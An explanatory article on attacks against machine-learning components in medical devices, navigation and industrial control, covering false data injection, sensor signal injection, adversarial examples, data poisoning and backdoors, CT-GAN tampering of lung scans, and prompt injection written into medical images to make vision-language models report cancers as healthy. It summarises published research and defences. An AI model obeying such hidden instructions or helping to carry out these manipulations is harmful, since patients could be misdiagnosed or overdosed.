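# Security of AI in medical devices, navigation and infrastructure control against manipulated outputs

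## How the output of a medical, navigation or control system can be made wrong

Medical devices, navigation systems and industrial controllers turn physical measurements into outputs that people or machines act on, such as a diagnosis, an insulin dose, a position on a chart or a command to a pump. For most of their history, engineers wrote the rules for that conversion by hand. A growing number of products now use machine learning for part of it, which means a program derives the rules from examples. *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices* (Mitra, Hallajiyan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the US medical device regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), had authorised more than 1,000 devices with machine learning by December 2024. About three quarters of them were for radiology.

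A device's AI component is the part whose behaviour is learned from data. It works alongside sensors, conventional software, network links and a screen. The measurement chain is the whole path from the sensor through transmission, storage and the model to the display or the actuator (the pump, valve or motor that acts on the output). A wrong output can start anywhere along this chain. The cause may be output manipulation, where someone deliberately makes the output wrong; a fault, where a part breaks or wears out; or drift, where the world changes and no longer matches the data the model learned from. The person at the screen often cannot tell whether any of these has happened, or which one.

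### One reading, from sensor to pump

*SAMD* (Hallajiyan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a blood glucose system for people with diabetes. A meter measures the patient's glucose about every five minutes and sends the reading to a phone app. The app stores and displays the reading and passes it to a model in the cloud, which combines it with the patient's physiological characteristics and predicts an insulin dose. The phone receives the dose and either forwards it to an insulin pump or displays it for the patient to inject.

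An attacker can make a medical model recommend the wrong insulin dose without altering the model. If the attacker changes a normal glucose reading to a very high one before it reaches the cloud, a model working as designed will recommend insulin that the patient does not need. This attack, called false data injection, replaces true measurements with false but plausible ones before a model or controller uses them. Mitra and colleagues consider it the easiest attack to carry out on a finished medical model and the hardest to detect.

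An attacker who targets a sensor manipulates physical signals rather than data. *SoK* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of sensor attacks, sorts the known methods by how the false signal gets in. Some use the quantity that the sensor measures, but outside the intended range. For example, a microphone built for audible sound also responds to ultrasound, and very strong light drives an optical sensor to its maximum reading. Others use a different quantity. Sound at a gyroscope's resonant frequency shakes its moving parts, so the gyroscope reports a rotation that didn't happen, and a wire inside a device can pick up radio energy as an antenna would. The attacker needs no password or network connection, but usually has to get close. Most of the sound and radio methods work only at short range and need bulky, expensive equipment, and radio interference also requires the attacker to find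 out beforehand how the target responds. Interference sent along a power cable travels further.

An attacker needs network access to tamper with the link between devices. *DSTAN-Med* (2026), which deals with patient monitors, lists three ways to get it: intercepting unencrypted traffic, taking over the gateway that collects readings from many devices, or imitating the short-range radio of a wearable sensor. Taking over the gateway is the most useful, because it lets the attacker interfere over a long period without going near the patient. The attacker can then keep the false readings below the alarm threshold, so that a real emergency triggers no alarm, or set off false alarms until the staff stop believing the monitor.

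The phone then stores the data, as the scan archive does in a radiology department. An attacker who has an account on the machine that stores the data, or who can exploit a flaw in its software, can alter the data after the measurement and before anyone reads it.

Much of this equipment comes from companies other than the maker of the model. The patient or clinic often does the final assembly, pairing one firm's app with another firm's meter, so the maker cannot know at design time which weaknesses the accessories will bring. Mitra and colleagues examined 15 authorised devices and found a possible route for false data in 11. Hallajiyan and colleagues contrast this with cars and industrial control, where a single manufacturer typically integrates the whole system. That contrast is probably too sharp. *Differentiation Between Faults and Cyberattacks through Combined Analysis of Cyberspace Logs*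 (Ahsan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes grid software that coordinates rooftop solar panels, household batteries and electric cars, which are unlikely to all come from one manufacturer.

The model itself is open to attacks that conventional software does not face. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, classify them by what the attacker controls and knows:

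- An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, on purpose, so that the model gives the wrong output. It requires control over what the finished model receives.
- Data poisoning corrupts the training data so that the finished model errs. It requires influence over some of those data, and may need no access to the device in use. In the backdoor variant the attacker needs both, planting a pattern during training and presenting the same pattern later to trigger the error.
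- Prompt injection works only on language models. The attacker places text in the material that the model reads, and the model follows it as an instruction. The attacker need not be the user: a sentence hidden in a document that a clinician gives the model to summarise would do.

Attackers can also tamper with a system's output after the model has produced it. An attacker who controls the computer that draws the screen, for example the one from which operators run a waterworks, can change what people see while every measurement and calculation remains correct. An attacker on the link to the actuator can change what the device does, so that a pump delivers a different dose from the correct one shown on the screen.

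### Why a small change can move a model

False data injection works on any system, whether or not it uses machine learning. Adversarial examples exploit the way a model adds up its inputs. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) showed that even a simple linear model can be vulnerable to them.

Take a model that multiplies each input x by a weight w and adds up the products. Its score is

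w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ.

Suppose the attacker may change each input by at most a small amount ε. The most damaging choice is to raise every input whose weight is positive by ε and to lower every input whose weight is negative by ε. Each product then grows by ε times the size of its weight, and the score rises by

ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|).

An image of 100 by 100 pixels gives a model 10,000 inputs. If each input has a weight of size 0.01, an attacker who changes every pixel by ε = 0.01 in the direction that raises the score adds 0.0001 per pixel, or 1.0 in total. In a logistic regression, which converts the score into a probability, moving the score from −0.5 to +0.5 raises the predicted chance of disease from 38% to 62%.

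Random errors of the same size barely change the score, because the positive and negative contributions mostly cancel. Their typical effect is 0.0001 times the square root of 10,000, or 0.01, which is a hundredth of the change the attacker causes. So a model can perform well on noisy data and still fail against someone who knows which direction to shift each input.

How far an attacker can move a model's output depends as much on the number of inputs as on ε, the largest change allowed to each input. If a dosing model reads only a dozen numbers, an attacker who wants to move its output far will generally have to change a reading by an amount that would be obvious next to the true value. Changes too small to notice are mainly a problem for images, sound and other inputs with thousands of values.

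Goodfellow and colleagues tested the idea on handwritten digits. A logistic regression that told 3s from 7s was wrong on 1.6% of ordinary test images and on 99% of altered ones. The alterations were visible, at a quarter of the range from blank to ink, but people could still read the digits. A neural network for photographs could be fooled by a much smaller alteration. In the printed example, its answer changed when each pixel was changed by about the smallest step that an ordinary digital image can record. The researchers argued that neural networks are vulnerable because their designers make them behave almost linearly so that they are easier to train.

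Training a network on images altered to cause errors makes it misread fewer of them. In one digit-reading network, this training cut the error rate on such images from 89.4% to 17.9%, while training with random noise left it near 90%. When the network trained on altered images still misread one, its average confidence was 81%.

Those are laboratory results on an easy task, but later work has not solved the problem. Vassilev and colleagues recount how stronger attacks defeated one published defence after another, and the defences that have held up reduce accuracy or require a great deal of computation. The attacker does not need to know the model's weights. Recent methods can find an adversarial example by sending the model inputs and observing its outputs, typically with fewer than 1,000 queries. Attackers outside the laboratory may use simpler methods. Researchers examined 4,600 web pages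 that a commercial fraud detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples, which fraudsters had made by cropping, masking and blurring.

### Drift

Drift is a loss of accuracy over time caused by a change in the data a model receives or in how those data relate to the outcome. It can happen without an attacker or a broken part. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard kinds, which differ in what changes and what stays the same.

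Sometimes only the inputs change, and a given set of measurements still implies the same risk. For example, a model trained on younger patients may do badly when it is later used on older ones, because its training data included few of them. *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* points out that a new screening routine can have the same effect if it makes scarce a laboratory value that the model relies on heavily.

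A disease can also become more or less common while the patients who have it look the same as before. Suppose a model catches 90% of cases and wrongly flags 10% of healthy people. If one patient in ten has the disease, half of the model's alarms are correct, but if one in fifty has it, only about 16% are. The nurse who answers the alarms will find the model much less reliable in the second case, even though the model hasn't changed.

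In the remaining kind, usually called concept drift, the relation between inputs and outcome changes. For example, a new treatment may save patients who would previously have died, so measurements that used to predict death no longer do.

Butler and colleagues write that shifts in healthcare usually occur in combination, and textbook examples support this. *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring* presents the COVID-19 pandemic as a case of concept drift in models that forecast hospital occupancy, but it also describes a sharp move in admissions towards high-risk patients, which is a change in inputs. Some parts of a combined shift can be measured separately. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, a study of a risk score in the US Veterans Health Administration, tracked how common the outcome was and, independently, how much each input had changed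 between the first and last year.

Even a good measurement of the shift may not reveal its cause. Butler and colleagues imagine a prediction model that fails when a second hospital adopts it. The input data look different there, so the investigators apply the usual correction, which gives more weight to training patients who resemble the new ones, but it does not help. The two hospitals use different monitors, which give different numbers for the same patient, so the investigators need to calibrate the measurements instead.

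### Telling an attack from a fault or drift

That example could as easily have involved a failing or tampered monitor, and the numbers on the screen would have looked much the same. The right response depends on the cause. A technician can deal with a fault, but an attack requires staff to cut off the compromised equipment and find out what else the intruder reached. If the model has drifted, it needs to be recalibrated or retrained. Retraining is especially harmful during an attack, because the false data become training data. Vassilev and colleagues describe this danger for the learned detectors that monitor industrial plants. Operators often retrain these detectors on recent data to follow slow changes in the plant, and an attacker who gets false signals into that data can teach the detectors to ignore a later attack.

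Records from real use do little to show how often each cause occurs. Mitra and colleagues cite a study of adverse event reports on medical devices with machine learning, in which over 80% of the events involved problems acquiring data. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) reviewed 943 reports to the FDA and found that 91% were filed as "malfunction", a category that does not fit drift. They often could not tell whether the AI component had played any part.

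*Attributing Sensor Deviations to Degradation, Weather, or Attack in Oilfield Digital Twins* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Abed, 2026) gives a better idea of how hard it is to tell an attack from wear or weather. The study modelled four oil wells with 15 instruments and simulated sensor wear, heat and dust, and false data. A digital twin, here a set of physical equations fitted to normal operation, calculated how the readings should relate to one another. An AI component then classified the cause of any mismatch.

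The system detected attacks in a median of 1.7 hours, compared with 7.3 hours for faults. It identified only 42% of attacks as attacks when the alarm was raised, and 73% six hours later. Early on, an attack resembles a fault, and some pairs were designed to be inseparable. A sensor that slowly wears out produces readings statistically similar to those of a sensor that an attacker slowly pushes upwards. How often such pairs occur in a real oilfield is unknown, so the percentages matter less than the gap between detecting a problem and identifying its cause.

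The detector itself failed when it was moved unchanged to a simulated site with different wells and a warmer climate. Its score fell from 0.82 at the original site to 0.15, out of a maximum of 1. Refitting the twin on normal data from the new site raised the score to 0.83, but this fix depends on someone being able to verify that the "normal" data contain no attacks.

Ahsan and colleagues argue that measurements alone are not enough and that investigators should combine them with computer logs. Their method traces a suspicious measurement through the control software, back to where the value entered and forward to the command it influenced. It also looks for log events that match a known pattern of attack or fault. They tried it on five case studies from power systems, including one designed to show how the method can reach the wrong answer. The method is only partly automatic, and it works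 only if the logs have been kept.

### What encryption and authentication leave open

Encryption prevents outsiders from reading a message. Authentication lets the receiver check who sent it and whether anyone altered it on the way. Used properly, they stop most attacks on the link between devices, and it is a failing when a hospital or plant does not use them.

Encryption and digital signatures protect a reading only after the sensor has produced it. *Sensor Security* (2022) explains that the light, sound or radio energy reaching a sensor is not encrypted, so the sensor cannot distinguish a genuine signal from a false one. *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2019) likewise notes that a sensor can remain open to injected signals even when cryptography protects its communications. If interference makes a glucose sensor read far too high, the meter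 encrypts and signs the false value, and the cloud service confirms that the signature is valid. Similarly, a ship's receiver that has computed a false position from imitation satellite signals can pass it to the chart display over a secure cable. A compromised phone can also alter a reading before signing it.

### Safety envelopes, cross-checks and human review

No one can guarantee that every input is true, so designers also try to limit the effects of false ones. A safety envelope is a set of simple, checkable limits that override a model's output when it leaves a safe range. For example, an insulin pump may have a limit on how much insulin it can deliver in an hour.

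A common safeguard is the Simplex architecture, which *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) traces to the testing of new controllers on safety-critical equipment. A high-performance controller that nobody has proved safe normally runs the system. A monitor checks whether the system is within safe bounds and, if it is not, switches control to a simpler controller whose behaviour engineers can verify. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the aim as restricting the learned controller's authority, which is far easier than verifying that controller.

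A safety envelope limits the harm a wrong output can do, but an output within it can still be wrong. For example, an insulin dose can be twice what the patient needs and still be below the maximum. The monitor also needs its own measurements, because a rule that stops insulin when glucose is low fails if the sensor reads falsely high. Limits that don't depend on any reading, such as a fixed hourly maximum, are cruder but much harder to fool.

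Cross-checks can expose a false reading by comparing it with another source. They work better the more independent the sources are. Identical copies of a system tend to fail together, especially when they contain learned components, so *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) favours different algorithms or different kinds of sensor. Xiao and colleagues agree that falsifying the readings of several sensors at once is difficult, but list ways around the difficulty. Interference through a shared power supply can reach all the sensors. Software that merges their readings may also rely on whichever sensor seems most certain at the moment, so an attacker who falsifies that sensor's reading controls the result.

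Physical laws provide another check. For example, the flows from four wells must add up to the flow in the pipe they share. In the oilfield simulation, removing the twins that tested such relations cut the system's score from about 0.82 to 0.58. An attacker who knew the equations and altered seven sensors together so that the equations still nearly balanced escaped detection in more than half of the trials.

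Human review is the remaining general defence. Aljumaily and colleagues let their system pass doubtful alarms to an analyst, which lowered the average cost of an incident from 3.74 to 3.18 on their illustrative scale. Delaying the decision by six hours lowered it to 2.56. However, the analyst had a heavy workload, receiving 55% of all real anomalies when the system decided at the time of the alarm. The calculation also assigned no cost to the delay, and they estimate that waiting is no longer worthwhile once an attack does even modest damage per hour. A six-hour delay might be acceptable to an oil company for some instruments, but not to a patient on an insulin pump.

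A reviewer also needs information from outside the chain that produced the output. A patient who doubts the app can test a drop of blood with a second meter, and a plant operator can send someone to read the gauge on the tank.

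## Medical scans altered before anyone reads them

A CT scanner takes X-ray measurements from many angles, and a computer assembles them into a stack of cross-sections through the body. The scanner's workstation sends the stack to a central archive, the picture archiving and communication system (PACS), and a radiologist opens it from there minutes or days later. Scanners, archives and viewing programs share a standard file format, DICOM.

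Someone who alters a scan on its way from the scanner to the radiologist can change the diagnosis without going near the patient. Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) demonstrated this with lung cancer in *CT-GAN*. They used AI to alter the scans, then tested whether the results fooled three radiologists and an AI cancer screening program. The attack did not depend on AI in the scanner or the archive. The experiment is old by the standards of image generation, but it covered both the hospital network and the reading of the scans.

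### Adding and removing a lung nodule

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of neural networks trained against each other. One, the generator, creates images, while the other tries to tell them from real ones, and each improves in response to the other. After training, an attacker needs only the generator.

Mirsky and colleagues trained two generators to fill in the blanked-out centre of a small block of a real lung scan so that it fitted the surrounding tissue. One learned from blocks containing nodules (round lumps of tissue) 10 to 16 millimetres across, so it filled every blank with a nodule of roughly that size. The other learned from blocks with nothing larger than harmless specks under 3 millimetres, so it replaced a tumour with tissue that looked healthy.

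The program worked on small blocks because a full lung scan can contain over 157 million volume elements, and the GANs of the time could handle about 2 million pixels. The surrounding tissue in each block also let the generator make a new nodule attach to nearby airways or the lung wall, as a real tumour would. Resizing had left the block smoother than the rest of the scan, so the program added noise before pasting it back.

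The researchers trained the system on a free and fairly small public collection of 888 scans. It held 169 nodules of the right size, which they turned into 11,323 examples by flipping, shifting and rotating them. The trained system altered a scan in milliseconds without human help, so malware could run it inside a hospital network that has no internet connection, before the radiologist opens the file.

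A cruder automatic method failed. A program pasted ready-made nodules into ten healthy scans, which the researchers mixed with ten scans of real cancer. One of the radiologists identified all ten fakes but also wrongly rejected three genuine scans. The pasted nodules cut across airways, and their noise did not match the surrounding scan.

### Where the images could be intercepted

An attacker who controls the archive server, or the wiring between it and the scanners, can reach every scan that passes through. An attacker who controls one radiologist's computer can reach only the scans opened on it. Some scans also arrive on discs that patients bring from another clinic. A quick search by Mirsky and colleagues found 1,849 medical image servers and 842 PACS servers exposed to the internet, which made them easier to reach.

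With a hospital's permission, the researchers also tested whether they could intercept scans on its network. In 30 seconds, they connected a small computer between a CT scanner's workstation and the network. They could then control the small computer wirelessly from the waiting room, about 20 metres away. They scanned a medical dummy, and the scan crossed the network twice, first without encryption and then over a protocol meant to encrypt it. Its contents were readable both times. Within ten minutes, the device had also collected the usernames and passwords of more than 27 members of staff.

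This hospital's practices were apparently typical. The supplier of its archive software, which had over 2,000 installations worldwide, told the researchers that its customers did not encrypt this internal traffic. Many hospitals had old equipment that could not handle encryption, and some assumed that a network without a direct internet connection didn't need it.

### The blind and the informed trial

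The reading trials used altered scans from the public collection, not scans intercepted in the hospital. Three radiologists, with two, five and seven years of experience, first diagnosed 80 complete lung scans without knowing that any were altered. The screening program, which had won a million-dollar lung cancer competition in 2017, processed the same scans. The wrong diagnoses, counted by patient, were as follows.

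| Scans in the blind trial | Number of scans | Wrong readings by the three radiologists | Wrong readings by the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer added | 30 | 89 of 90 | 30 of 30 |
| Cancer removed | 30 | 81 of 90 | 26 of 30 |
| Genuine, healthy | 10 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 10 |
| Genuine, with cancer | 10 | 1 of 30 | 0 of 10 |

Mirsky and colleagues describe the program as completely fooled, but in their results it still found cancer in four of the 30 patients whose tumours they had removed from the scans. They also give two averages for how often removals fooled the radiologists, 94% and 95.8%, while the count by patient gives 90%. These discrepancies don't change the outcome much, since the radiologists still misread almost all the altered scans, despite being almost perfect on genuine ones.

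The radiologists agreed that a third of the patients with false nodules added to their scans needed immediate surgery or a biopsy, and that all of them needed follow-up. When the researchers asked afterwards whether anything had looked abnormal, one radiologist mentioned some noise near the site of one removal, but the others had noticed nothing.

For the second trial, the researchers explained the attack and asked the same radiologists to find the fake, real and removed nodules in 20 new scans, five of each type. The warning reduced the attack's success rate from 99.2% to 70% for added cancers, but only from 95.8% to 90% for removed ones. (The paper's introduction gives the rates after the warning as 60% and 87%.) With only 15 readings for each type of scan, each reading changes the rate by almost seven percentage points, so the difference between added and removed cancers is more informative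 than the exact rates. The radiologists also flagged genuine scans as fake and had little confidence in their decisions, and the researchers suspect that many radiologists would not report their suspicions. This trial tested only the radiologists because the program could not be warned.

Mirsky and colleagues argue that an attacker who adds a false tumour to a scan may not need the deception to last, although a biopsy should eventually expose it. A politician might resign on hearing the diagnosis, and even a patient whose doctors decide to wait faces months of repeat scans. The attacker could alter those scans too, since the team was able to make a false nodule appear to grow. Removing a real tumour from a scan is less likely to be discovered, because a patient whose scan looks clean may have no further tests.

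### Changes that only the model reacts to

Unlike CT-GAN, which changes what a person sees, adversarial examples can reverse a model's answer while leaving the image looking the same to a doctor. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018) tried them on three models they had built to resemble leading medical classifiers. One detected diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, one detected a collapsed lung in chest X-rays, and one detected melanoma in close-up photographs of skin.

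On unaltered images, the models were right 91.0% of the time for the retina, 94.9% for the chest and 87.6% for skin. When the researchers used full knowledge of a model to calculate changes too small to see, its accuracy fell to zero, and it gave its wrong answers with an average confidence of 100%. They then attacked without that knowledge, by calculating the changes on a second model they had trained separately. This reduced accuracy to 0.01% for the retina, 15.1% for the chest and 37.9% for skin.

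The second model had the same architecture as the target, which made the attack easier than it would be against an unfamiliar product. Finlayson and colleagues argue that real attackers would often have this advantage, because most successful medical image models at the time were adapted from a few well-known networks.

They also tested a visible patch, a patterned sticker calculated once and added to any image. When made without knowledge of the target model, it reduced accuracy to below 10% on all three tasks. A patch of the same size cut from a real image of the opposite diagnosis left accuracy between 67.5% and 92.1%, so the effect did not come merely from covering part of the image.

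A doctor looking at an invisibly altered X-ray still sees the same collapsed lung, so human review is a defence here if someone reviews the image and the case is clear. CT-GAN would probably fool the same doctor. *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* (Zhou, Zuley and colleagues, 2021) tested a diagnostic model and five radiologists on mammograms altered by a GAN. According to AuntMinnie's report on the study, *Tampered medical images can fool both AI and radiologists*, 69.1% of the altered images fooled the model. Hiding cancer worked on 42 of 44 images, and adding it worked on 209 of 319. The radiologists were between 29% and 71% accurate at telling the fakes from real mammograms.

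### Billing fraud and the easier ways to cheat

Finlayson, who restated the argument in the journal *Science* in 2019, expected attackers to be motivated more often by money than by murder. The United States spent about $3.3 trillion on healthcare in 2016, and one study estimated that medical fraud cost up to $272 billion in 2011. Insurers often require a test result before they pay. Finlayson and colleagues predicted that insurers would eventually also require a model's confirmation, and that anyone who could manipulate the model's output without detection would control the payment.

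The main scenario involves a dermatologist who earns a fee for each procedure. The insurer runs every skin photograph through a model to confirm that surgery is necessary, and the dermatologist adds adversarial noise to the photographs so that the model always confirms it. The scenario builds on the real case of a Florida dermatologist who was sentenced to 22 years in prison after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary procedures, though without using adversarial examples. An insurer required to cover eye surgery whenever a model confirms the disease could also cheat, by adding noise to mildly positive images so that it pays for fewer operations. A drug company could add noise to the scans used to measure whether tumours shrank in a trial.

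A dishonest clinic could also cheat in simpler ways, such as sending in a photograph of somebody else's melanoma or billing for a more expensive treatment than the patient needed. Finlayson and colleagues respond to the first of these by pointing out that retinas, X-rays and skin photographs are often as distinctive as fingerprints, so an insurer can check a new image against the patient's earlier ones and against everything the clinic has already submitted. Such checks would catch a borrowed image but not adversarial noise, which leaves the identifying features alone. In a borderline case, even an expert reviewer could not say that the model's answer was wrong.

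The reply holds only if the insurer runs identity checks and lets a model decide. If payment depends on a code the doctor types in, a cheat has no reason to alter the image. AI image editing has since further weakened the case for adversarial examples. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, warn that a person could use a general-purpose AI model to make their own normal X-ray look diseased and then use it in an insurance claim. They did not test whether such a claim would succeed, or whether the edited X-ray would still match the patient's earlier ones.

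None of these studies reports a case in which someone maliciously altered a patient's scan in clinical use. The hospital test involved a dummy, the reading trials used research images, and the billing schemes were hypothetical. The lack of reported cases is only weak evidence that this has not happened, because a successful alteration will look like an ordinary misdiagnosis if nobody can compare the scan with a trustworthy original.

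### Instructions hidden in an image

Vision-language models, which take both images and text as input, are vulnerable to prompt injection, and an attacker can write the instruction inside the image. Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, tested this on four models from 2024. They used 18 images of easily visible cancers that had been confirmed by tissue samples. Nine were CT, MRI or ultrasound scans of the liver. The rest were photographs of melanomas, endoscopic images of the gut, and microscope images of stained tissue.

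The researchers asked each model to describe the image and added an instruction to report the organ as healthy. They put the instruction in the accompanying text, in the image itself, or in another image that the model received just before. The writing in the images was large and clear, very faint, or tiny. Across 594 attacks, the models missed far more cancers than they did without the instruction.

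| Model | Cancers missed without the instruction | Cancers missed with it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

Faint and tiny writing worked about as well as clear writing on GPT-4o and Reka Core. Faint writing was less effective on the two Claude models. Claude 3 missed 14% of the cancers when the writing was faint and 69% when it was clear, presumably because it could not read the faint writing. An instruction in the preceding image did less harm overall than one in the text or the image itself.

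The researchers tried three defences. They told the model to answer ethically, had a second copy of the model check the first answer for signs of manipulation, and combined the two. Only Claude 3.5 improved significantly. The ethical instruction reduced the share of attacks that succeeded against it from 64.8% to 27.8%.

An attacker could add the text without breaking into the hospital. An outside imaging centre could add it before sending the images on a disc, or a malicious browser extension could add it when a doctor uploads a picture to a model. But the experiment was small, and newer models have replaced all four that were tested. Even with no attack, those four missed between 17% and 41% of obvious cancers.

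More recent models still give text too much weight. *Text Over Image* (Chiu, Chung and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 17 of them, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, could tell genuine medical images from AI-made ones. Each image came with a short patient record, in which the researchers changed only the stated source, a plain label containing no instruction. When the label described genuine images as AI-edited, accuracy on those images fell by an average of 61.1 percentage points. On one set of chest X-rays, the accuracy of MedGemma-27B, a medical model from Google, fell from 97.6% to zero.

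An attacker could use this to discredit a true scan. Telling the model to ignore the field barely helped. With that instruction, MedGemma-27B recovered only 1.8% of its lost answers on skin images. A more effective defense blanked out the suspicious field, checked whether the answer changed, and otherwise judged by the image. It recovered at least 99% of MedGemma's lost answers on each of the three image sets, though the researchers measured it only on cases where the label had already caused an error.

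### Can people or models recognise a false image?

Most recent trials have used entirely synthetic images. *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (Radiological Society of North America, 2026) describes one in which Mickael Tordjman of the Icahn School of Medicine and colleagues gave 17 radiologists from six countries two sets of X-rays, 264 in all, half of them AI-generated. The first set, with fakes made by ChatGPT, covered several parts of the body. The radiologists initially thought they were rating image quality. When asked whether they had noticed anything unusual, seven of the 17 spotted the fakes, as Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reported. The widely quoted 41% is this share of radiologists, not the share of images they caught.

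Once the radiologists knew that some X-rays were fake, they sorted real from fake with 74.8% accuracy in the first set and 70% in the second. The second set contained only chest X-rays, and its fakes came from a specialised generator. Years of experience made no difference. The fakes tended to look too perfect, with overly smooth bones and very clean fractures. Four AI models were tested on the same images. JUCM's *Deepfake X-Rays Could Be Hard To Spot* reports that on the first set, GPT-4o, which had made the fakes, was 85% accurate and GPT-5 was 83% accurate, while Llama 4 Maverick and Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed below 60%.

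Newer generators and a real starting image make fake scans harder to spot. Wang and colleagues used gpt-image-2 and Gemini 3 Pro's image model to generate 1,280 chest X-rays showing disease, half from a written description alone and half from a description plus a real, healthy X-ray. Four radiologists judged these one at a time, mixed with 320 real X-rays. They recognised 56.1% of the fakes made from text alone and 34.0% of those built on a real X-ray. They also called 7.6% of the real images fake.

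The researchers then showed each radiologist the fakes they had missed that were built on a real X-ray, each next to a genuine X-ray of the same disease. The radiologists picked the fake in 79.1% of the pairs for gpt-image-2 and 84.4% for Gemini, where guessing would give 50%. So the flaws were visible but hard to notice without a comparison, and a radiologist at work rarely has a matching genuine image. The trial also made it unusually easy to be suspicious, because the radiologists knew they were looking for fakes and four in five images were fake.

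How often radiologists recognise synthetic scans varies greatly with the generator and the type of scan. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists can identify three out of four AI-generated images* describes a test in which 182 radiologists recognised 91% of synthetic X-rays but 70% of synthetic CT images. The test used only 30 images and an adapted version of Stable Diffusion, an openly available generator. In *Generative adversarial networks-based Image-to-Image translation allows tumor consistency prediction*, two neuroradiologists recognised 19.3% of synthetic MRI images of pituitary tumours. They also called 16.7% of the real images synthetic, so they could hardly tell the two apart.

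A hospital intruder is more likely to edit a patient's real scan than to replace it. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *MedForge*, built a test for this case from 90,000 chest X-rays, brain scans and retinal photographs. A third were unaltered, a third had disease added by one of ten image-editing tools, and a third had disease removed by the same tools. Gemini 3 Pro judged 69% of the test images correctly, while Qwen3-VL-Plus judged 56% correctly, little better than a coin toss. In the trial by Chiu and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash detected 19% of edited chest X-rays of children when it also had the patient's record, and 12% when the record named a hospital as the source.

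Purpose-built detectors do far better. Chen and colleagues trained one that was 99.2% accurate on their own test, and 93.9% accurate when they left four of the ten editors out of its training. The second figure probably overstates how well it detects the work of unfamiliar editors, because the test still included real images and the six editors it had seen. *Toward Medical Deepfake Detection* (2025), which covered six types of image and twelve generators, also reports a detector that outperformed human experts. For three-dimensional scans, *HexMIL* (2026) tested a detector on CT-GAN's own images, and reports better results than competing detectors on types of generator it had not been trained on.

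Altered scans must be very rare in hospitals, so even an excellent detector would raise mostly false alarms. The MedForge detector wrongly flagged about 0.76% of genuine images. If one scan in 10,000 were altered, it would raise about 76 false alarms for every alteration it caught, and staff would soon stop investigating its alarms.

### Signing images at the scanner

A digital signature can reveal tampering without anyone having to judge how the image looks. The scanner computes a short code from the file and signs it with a secret key. The viewing program recomputes the code and checks the signature with the matching public key. If even one pixel has changed, the check fails. This would expose changes made by CT-GAN on the cable or in the archive, as well as adversarial noise or hidden writing added to the stored file. Mirsky and colleagues call signatures the best way to detect their attack,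 provided that the viewing program verifies them. The program must also reject unsigned files, because otherwise an attacker could avoid the check by removing the signature.

A signature on a scan, like one on a glucose reading, does not help if the data were false before signing, for example because of malware on the scanner's workstation. Finlayson and colleagues point out that an eye doctor could also stick an adversarial patch on the camera lens, which would make the manipulation part of the original image. Malware in the viewing program can alter the picture after the signature check. A signature also doesn't stop someone from filing one patient's genuine scan under another's name, unless it covers the patient's identity and the viewer compares that identity with the name on the file.

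Ordinary handling can also invalidate a signature. Wang and colleagues cropped their hospital's X-rays and saved them in a common picture format, and a signature on the original file would not be valid for the resulting copy. Signing at the scanner therefore does not protect an insurer or a court that accepts such copies.

Hospitals seem to rarely use signatures. In 2019 the DICOM format already supported them and some archive suppliers offered the feature, but Mirsky and colleagues had never seen it used. In 2026 RSNA still listed signatures at capture among the recommended safeguards, along with invisible watermarks, which suggests that signatures are not yet routine. Hospitals are slow to replace shared technical systems. Finlayson and colleagues note that in 2013 most hospitals still classified diseases with a coding system from 1978, even though its successor came out in 1990.

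## Glucose readings and automated insulin dosing

People with type 1 diabetes do not produce insulin, the hormone that lets the body's tissues take up glucose from the blood. They have to take it in amounts that change with meals and exercise. An automated insulin delivery system handles much of this dosing. A continuous glucose monitor, a small sensor under the skin, measures glucose, and software on a phone or in the pump uses the readings to adjust the dose every five minutes.

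Some of this software uses little AI. Venugopalan, Vijayanand and colleagues wrote in *GlucOS* (2024) that no automated delivery system at the time used a deep neural network. Makers preferred older methods such as linear regression and model predictive control, which give consistent results that people can check. Some apps that only recommend a dose, such as the FDA-cleared d-Nav, rely more on machine learning. According to Hallajiyan and colleagues, d-Nav calculates a dose from the patient's glucose history, meals and sleep, and the patient or a caregiver then sets the pump.

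### How a false reading becomes an overdose

Glucose readings in the United States are in milligrams per decilitre of blood (mg/dL), and people with diabetes try to keep theirs between 70 and 180. Below 70 they have hypoglycaemia, which in severe cases causes unconsciousness, seizures or death.

A falsely high glucose reading is a more urgent danger than a falsely low one because it can cause the pump to deliver too much insulin. Venugopalan and colleagues note that too much insulin can kill within hours, while too little takes days. The pump cannot remove insulin it has already delivered, which can take up to six hours to act fully. The patient can only offset an overdose by eating sugar, and may not do so if asleep or confused.

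Take a patient whose glucose is 100 mg/dL and whose target is 110. One unit of insulin lowers this patient's glucose by 50 mg/dL. A simple rule for the correction dose is

dose = (reading − target) / drop per unit.

At the true reading of 100 mg/dL, the result is negative, so the system gives no correction. If an attacker or a failing sensor changes the reading to 180, the dose becomes (180 − 110) / 50 = 1.4 units. That dose lowers glucose by 70 mg/dL, from 100 to 30, which is life-threatening.

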